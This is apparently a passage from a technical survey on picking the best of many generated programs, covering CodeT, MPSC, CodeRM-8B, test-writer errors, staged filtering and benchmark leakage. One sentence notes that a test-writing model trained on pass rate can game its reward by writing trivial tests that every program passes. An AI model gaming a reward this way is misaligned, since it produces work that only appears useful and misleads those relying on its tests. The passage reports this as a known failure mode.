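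### Choosing N

A developer can measure the whole curve from one batch of samples:

1. Collect problems that resemble the intended use, have reliable tests and play no part in the final evaluation. Split them into two halves.
2. Draw a pool for each problem at the temperature the system will use, with at least twice as many candidates as the largest N under consideration. A pool of 128 covers values up to 64.
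3. Score every candidate once with the reward model and run the tests on it once.
4. For N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, compute the oracle score with the pass@k formula and the selected score with the best-of-N subset formula. Plot both, and add the greedy score as a horizontal line.
5. On the first half of the problems, find where the selected curve flattens or starts to fall, and take the smallest N that gets there.
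6. Measure the selected score at that N on the second half. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck, so the first half's figure is likely to be too high.

The gap between the curves indicates what to change next. If the oracle score keeps rising while the selected score is flat, the reward model is the bottleneck, and more samples will mostly be wasted. If both are flat, the generator has run out of new correct programs, and a higher temperature or a second generator may help more than a larger pool. If the selected curve never rises above the greedy line, it is better to generate a single program with greedy decoding.

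When a paired test can't tell two values of N apart, the smaller one saves computing and leaves less room for an overrated program.

Iyengar automates a similar process in a system called SPLIT, which uses a small set of labelled samples to choose the generators, the number of samples and how strictly to verify. On programming-contest problems, with the public example tests as the verifier, its choices came within about 0.6 points of the best choice in hindsight. On SWE-bench Verified, the right strictness depended on the number of patches sampled per bug. With only one, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second patch to fall back on. SPLIT used no verifier for one patch, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

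SPLIT was less accurate at predicting the results of highest-score selection for sample sizes beyond those in its data. On SWE-bench Verified, its forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average, while extending a fitted curve was off by 1.6. The forecast depends on the few candidates with the highest scores, and a small sample includes hardly any of them. The pool in step 2 therefore has to be large enough to measure the biggest N directly, and the developer has to draw a new pool whenever the generator changes.

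## Running the candidates to test them

A reward model works from a program's text, and a serious mistake may barely change that text. In Python, for example, `7 / 2` is 3.5, but with one extra character `7 // 2` is 3. Orlanski and colleagues examined programs that their reward models had ranked near the top but that failed the first test. The errors included using the wrong division sign and deleting items from a list while looping over it. Running a program on a test can expose such errors because a test pairs an input with the output the program should produce. Voting on behaviour also runs the code, but it has no expected outputs, so it measures only whether candidates agree.

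The candidates must run in a sandbox, because a generated program might loop forever, fill the memory or delete files. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, run each program in a separate process with restricted access to the system, and limit it to five seconds and 512 megabytes. The code must also be complete and behave the same way every time, which rules out half-finished functions and many programs with a graphical interface. Users rarely supply tests, so most systems have a language model write them, and it may get the expected outputs wrong.

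### CodeT

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had one model write both the programs and the tests:

1. The model samples 100 programs for the problem at temperature 0.8. The prompt leaves out any example inputs and outputs.
2. The model then sees the function's header with an empty body, a comment about checking correctness and the word `assert`, which it completes with an input and an expected output. It does this 100 times, and software keeps up to five tests from each attempt.
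3. Software runs every program on every test.
4. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and returns any program from the group with the highest score.

If $S_x$ is the set of programs in a group and $S_y$ the set of tests they pass, the score is

$$f = |S_x|\,|S_y|.$$

Suppose the task is to return the square of a number, and the model writes three programs and five tests:

| Program | `f(3) == 9` | `f(0) == 0` | `f(2) == 4` | `f(3) == 6` | `f(1) == 2` | Group score |
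|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x * x` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| `x ** 2` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| `x + x` | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The tests that expect 6 and 2 are wrong, and the doubling program passes both. It passes more tests than either correct program, but its group is smaller and loses. The same thing happened on a HumanEval problem about whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 30 programs that mishandled the boundary passed 226 tests, while a group of 61 correct programs passed 218. The correct group won because its number of programs multiplied by its number of passed tests was higher.

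Chen and colleagues compared CodeT with a version of AlphaCode's clustering, which ran the candidates on inputs from the generated tests but ignored the expected outputs. The comparison shows roughly what expected outputs add to a vote:

| Model | HumanEval, no selection | HumanEval, clustering | HumanEval, CodeT | MBPP, no selection | MBPP, clustering | MBPP, CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
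| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 55.1% | 65.8% | 58.1% | 62.0% | 67.7% |
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 39.6% | 44.5% | 45.9% | 51.5% | 55.4% |
| CodeGen-Mono-16B | 29.7% | 27.3% | 36.7% | 42.4% | 41.0% | 49.5% |
| InCoder-6B | 16.4% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 34.4% |

CodeT still helps newer models. Nunez and Najafirad report that using it to choose among eight candidates from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised pass@1 from 66.3% to 76.0% on part of MBPP and from 26.9% to 37.8% on LiveCodeBench.

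With code-davinci-002, using at most ten tests per problem raised the HumanEval score to 56.5%, about half the gain from using up to 500. Tests for longer problems take more compute to write, so *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) allows CodeT up to 500 tests on HumanEval+ but only 100 on LiveCodeBench.

CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree by chance and that the model's errors in programs and tests are independent. Neither assumption holds when the model misreads the task. With code-cushman-001, 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a correct program among the candidates but not in the top group. Chen and colleagues attribute about 20% of these failures to vague descriptions, missed corner cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description. One prompt asks for the "sum" of a list's first and last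 values. The top group had four programs that added up the whole list, and the correct group had three.

Better tests can substantially raise a weak generator's score. CodeGen's rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on HumanEval when code-davinci-002 wrote the tests. But code-davinci-002 scores 47.0% by writing one program itself, so using it only to write tests gains very little.

### Adding specifications

In *Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) object to treating tests as more reliable than programs when the same model wrote both. Their method, MPSC, has the model write specifications as well as programs and tests, and scores all three together.

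A specification here is a pair of small functions. The precondition checks whether an input is allowed, and the postcondition checks whether an output is acceptable for that input. For `largest`, the precondition would require a list of numbers. The postcondition would accept `None` for an empty list and otherwise require a number from the list that is at least as large as all the others.

Software then measures how well each pair of items agrees, as a weight $W_{ij}$ between 0 and 1:

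- A program and a test have weight 1 if the program passes the test, and 0 if it fails.
- A test and a specification have weight 1 if the test's input meets the precondition and its expected output meets the postcondition.
- A program and a specification have a weight equal to the share of inputs on which the program complies. An input that violates the precondition counts as compliance.

Each item gets a starting score $y_i$, and the final scores $f_i$ minimise

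$$\alpha \sum_{(i,j)} W_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2 \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \sum_i (f_i - y_i)^2.$$

The first sum brings the scores of agreeing items closer together, and the second keeps each score near its starting value. One choice of starting score extends CodeT's product by multiplying the number of programs that behave alike by the number of tests and the number of specifications they agree with. Another measures how much an item's text overlaps with that of other items of its kind.

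With 200 programs per problem from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Huang and colleagues report these pass@1 scores:

| Selector | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 58.8% |
| Output vote (MBR-Exec) | 73.0% | 62.1% |
| CodeT | 78.1% | 67.9% |
| MPSC, equal starting scores | 74.2% | 65.1% |
| MPSC, text overlap | 82.3% | 74.4% |
| MPSC, extended product | 83.4% | 73.5% |
| MPSC, examples in the prompt as trusted tests | 84.3% | 73.5% |

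With equal starting scores, MPSC did worse than CodeT, so agreement across the three kinds of output was not enough by itself.

Specifications have another advantage when several outputs are valid. In the contest problem about filling in question marks, a test whose expected output is "aa" rejects a correct program that returns "ab". A postcondition can accept both by checking that the question marks are gone, the other characters are unchanged and the second string's characters appear in order.

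### CodeRM-8B

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, use a simpler rule than CodeT and put the effort into the tests. Their system returns the candidate that passes the most tests:

$$C^* = \underset{C_i}{\arg\max} \sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{i,j},$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if candidate i passes test j and 0 if it fails. Each test can contain several inputs with expected outputs, and a candidate must get all of them right. In the squaring example this rule would choose the doubling program. It relies on having enough tests for their errors to matter less. In a pilot experiment with up to 100 tests per problem, more tests consistently improved the choice, especially on harder problems.

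To generate tests with less compute, Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter test writer, CodeRM-8B. They took coding questions with known solutions and had Llama-3.1-70B write tests for them. When the known solution failed a test, the model repaired the test using the error message. The researchers then removed tests that let through wrong programs from a weaker model, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. AceCoder also generates tests, but uses them to train a reward model that scores candidates without running them.

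CodeRM-8B can also generate more tests for harder problems, using a small classifier to estimate each problem's difficulty. With total compute held fixed, this added at most about half a point on MBPP+.

### A direct comparison

Ma and colleagues also ran a reward model, an output vote and several test-based methods on the same task, with 100 candidates per problem. Each method that used generated tests was limited to 100 model calls, and Llama-3.1-70B wrote the tests for all of them except CodeRM-8B. The table shows the results for two generators, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B.

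| Selector | HumanEval+, 8B | HumanEval+, 70B | MBPP+, 8B | MBPP+, 70B | LiveCodeBench, 8B | LiveCodeBench, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 53.6% | 73.7% | 49.2% | 69.3% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| Reward model (ArmoRM-8B) | 62.2% | 75.0% | 48.4% | 70.6% | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| Output vote (MBR-Exec) | 60.3% | 75.8% | 50.0% | 69.8% | 12.0% | 25.4% |
| CodeT | 65.3% | 76.2% | 59.2% | 69.9% | 12.6% | 25.9% |
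| MPSC | 59.7% | 75.5% | 53.3% | 70.9% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| Most tests passed, Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 65.3% | 71.9% | 13.3% | 28.5% |
| Most tests passed, CodeRM-8B | 72.0% | 78.7% | 66.7% | 72.4% | 15.2% | 27.7% |

Choosing the program that passed the most tests gave the highest score in every comparison, whichever model wrote the tests. The gains shrink as the model writing the programs improves. For programs by GPT-4o-mini, tests from CodeRM-8B raised the HumanEval+ score from 83.0% to 86.4%, or by five or six problems. All of these gains are over picking a program at random, since Ma and colleagues give no scores for greedy decoding.

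The reward model, ArmoRM, did worse than CodeT on HumanEval+ with all four generators tested. On MBPP+ it did worse than a random pick with three of the four. On LiveCodeBench it beat the vote, CodeT and MPSC with every generator, but by at most two problems out of 168. ArmoRM is a general-purpose model, and such models also did poorly in the AceCoder comparison, so these results don't show how a reward model trained on code would have done.

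The vote seems to have failed on LiveCodeBench because of its inputs, since functional majority voting gained ten points there with the benchmark's own inputs. MPSC's scores match those of a random pick to two decimal places for all four generators, which suggests that the material the model wrote did not separate the candidates. MPSC also scored lower than CodeT on HumanEval+ with every generator, whereas Huang and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-3.5 Turbo and a different budget.

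### When the generated tests are wrong

Generated tests are often wrong. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran tests from several models and counted how many had a wrong expected output. They also measured branch coverage, the share of a program's alternative paths that the tests exercise. The last column gives pass@1 on HumanEval+ when each model's tests were used to choose among programs from Llama-3-8B. Picking one of these programs at random scored 53.4%.

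| Test writer | Wrong expected output | Test crashes | Branch coverage | Selected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 64.7% | 2.4% | 97.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.8% | 20.7% | 73.2% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.3% | 9.4% | 89.5% | 70.6% |
| CVeDRL-0.6B | 12.8% | 1.3% | 97.5% | 72.1% |

GPT-4o gave the wrong expected output in 17% of its tests. Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train CVeDRL, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for writing tests that a correct program passes and that reach rarely used branches.

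CodeRM-8B's tests were wrong five times as often as CVeDRL's, but were equally good at selecting programs. Each had about seven assertions, against two or three in CVeDRL's, so there were more chances for an error. Ma and colleagues report a lower error rate for CodeRM-8B, with a single test failing correct programs 39% of the time. Qwen3-0.6B's tests had fewer wrong outputs than CodeRM-8B's but selected programs hardly better than a random pick, probably because many of the tests crashed or missed part of the code.

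A wrong test harms the ranking only if it favours a wrong program. Every candidate fails a test that requires `largest([3, 1, 2])` to return 7, so the ranking doesn't change. But a test that requires `largest([-5, -2])` to return 0 gives a point to the program that adds a zero to the list, and none to the correct ones. Chen and colleagues call a test "toxic" if some candidate passes it but the reference solution fails. Models that generated fewer toxic tests gained more from CodeT.

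Shi and colleagues derive a formula for how reliable the tests must be. Let p be the chance that a test's expected output is right, c the branch coverage, M the number of tests, N the number of candidates, q the chance that a candidate is correct and q′ the desired chance of choosing a correct one. The condition is

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{1+\sqrt{\frac{2}{M}\ln\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-q'}\,N\right)}}{1+c}.$$

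Suppose there are 16 candidates, half of them correct, with 95% coverage and a target of 90%. The tests must then be right at least 66% of the time if there are 100 of them, and 99% of the time if there are ten. Adding tests never lowers the requirement below 1/(1 + c), where c is the coverage, which is 51% here.

CodeRM-8B's tests were right only 33% of the time and still worked, so the condition is too strict in practice. The margin in the formula, p(1 + c) − 1, is the difference between two pass rates. A correct program passes a test with probability p, and a wrong program passes with probability 1 − pc if it passes every test whose expected output is wrong, so the formula treats all wrong tests as toxic.

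More reliable tests mainly save computation. CVeDRL's results levelled off at about ten tests, and its advantage over CodeRM-8B on Llama-3-8B's programs was clear with five tests but disappeared with 100.

Training a test writer can go wrong too. If the reward is the share of programs that pass, the model can earn it with trivial tests that every program passes. It also tends to keep writing tests for the same typical inputs. Nunez and Najafirad use a standard formula for the effect of such repetition. If the results of k tests have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

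$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. At a correlation of only 0.1, 100 tests are worth nine. During training, Nunez and Najafirad remove invalid tests, then tests with repeated inputs, then tests that exactly the same candidates pass. This raised average pass@1 by 1.7 points across five benchmarks. In CodeT, removing duplicate programs and tests made little difference.

Agreement between programs and tests can also help filter the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses CodeT's mutual scoring to discard tests that look invalid and keeps the rest as a test suite.

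### Cheap checks before the reward model

A developer with a good test suite may find it too slow to run on every candidate. Orlanski and colleagues studied staged selection, in which a quick check removes some candidates and a reward model ranks the rest. They first reported that this was 11.65 times faster than running the full test suite and 8.33% less accurate. In the February 2026 version of their paper, the figures are 11.64 times and 8.26%.

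Both figures are averages over three benchmarks and two reward models, with the first ten tests as the quick check. The 8.26% is a relative loss, so a fall from 50% to 46% would count as 8%. The 11.64 is the increase in speed, so the staged system is 12.64 times as fast. The individual results vary widely. Each cell below gives the best-of-64 score and the number of programs the selector checked per second, not counting the time to generate them.

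| Selector | HumanEval | MBPP | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B reward model alone | 81.4%, 64 | 69.7%, 133 | 6.3%, 23 |
| One test, then 1.5B reward model | 86.0%, 63 | 77.0%, 133 | 16.9%, 58 |
| Ten tests, then text vote | 92.5%, 651 | 86.1%, 345 | 17.1%, 121 |
| Ten tests, then 0.5B reward model | 90.0%, 135 | 85.2%, 169 | 17.5%, 73 |
| Ten tests, then 1.5B reward model | 90.1%, 73 | 86.6%, 121 | 18.1%, 66 |
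| All tests | 96.0%, 22 | 90.0%, 15 | 20.7%, 3 |

On HumanEval, the staged system was only 3.3 to 6.1 times as fast as running the full suite. On CodeContests it was 22 to 25 times as fast, but lost 13% to 15% of the accuracy.

Most of the improvement over the reward model alone comes from the tests. After ten tests remove the obvious failures, a vote on the text of the remaining programs beats both reward models on HumanEval and runs several times faster. On CodeContests, the larger reward model scores one point higher than the vote. Checking 100,000 CodeContests programs costs about $28 with the full test suite, $1.30 to $2.40 with a staged reward model, and less than $0.70 with a staged vote.

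Tests complement a reward model because they remove programs it might otherwise choose. Programs that failed the tests ranked 65th out of 128 on average, and some were near the top. Programs with syntax errors ranked 97th on average, so the reward model would seldom have chosen them anyway, and removing them added at most about a point on any of the three benchmarks. The choice of tests mattered little, since random subsets let through similar proportions of wrong programs.

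A reward model by itself is most useful when starting the code takes the most resources, such as when every candidate needs its own container. Orlanski and colleagues expect this to apply to large repositories, but they tested only single-file Python programs.

### Leakage from visible examples

The staged experiments filter programs with tests from the same suite that later grades them. This is reasonable for studying how to save time on a suite the developer already has, but the results don't show how well the selector would do without a test suite.

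The same problem can arise by accident. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the three assertions in an MBPP prompt are the tests that grade the answer, so a selector that runs them gets the oracle score. In HumanEval, the examples in the docstring also appear among the hidden tests. A problem has about two such examples on average and fewer than eight hidden tests, so a program that passes the examples has already passed a good part of the hidden tests.

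MPSC's best HumanEval score comes from the version that relies on these examples. That version beat the extended product by 0.9 points on HumanEval but had no advantage on HumanEval+, where the examples are a tiny part of the grading. Leakage would produce this pattern, although 0.9 points is only one or two problems.

Outside a benchmark, a selector should run the user's examples because they are legitimate evidence. To measure a selector fairly, an evaluator can remove the examples from the prompt, as CodeT does, or grade only on tests the selector has not seen. Ahmadi and colleagues avoided the problem because they ranked programs with a reward model and ran none of the tests until the final grading.

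### Choosing a selector

1. **Trusted tests exist.** Run all the candidates on all the tests and discard those that fail. If several pass, a vote on their outputs or a reward model can break the tie, as the verifier does in µCODE. If the suite is too slow, use about ten tests as a filter, choose among the survivors, and run the full suite on the chosen program before anyone relies on it.

2. **The code runs, but there are no tests.** Have the strongest affordable model write tests with expected outputs, and return the program that passes the most. CodeT's product is a reasonable alternative when there are few tests. If the model can write good inputs but can't work out the answers, as may happen with contest problems, discard the expected outputs and vote on behaviour. A large reward model trained on code, such as AceCodeRM-32B, is the other option.

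3. **Several outputs are valid.** Replace expected outputs with a function that checks whether an output is acceptable, and try the checker on a few known right and wrong answers first. If nobody can write a checker, use a reward model, which doesn't need the programs to agree.

4. **Nothing can run.** Use a reward model trained on code, provided it beats greedy decoding on similar problems. On MBPP, with candidates from two diffusion models, Ahmadi and colleagues got 50.6% and 62.0% with AceCodeRM-7B, against 41.3% and 55.6% with a vote on normalised program text. For very short functions a text vote may be enough. If neither method beats greedy decoding, generate one program and keep it.
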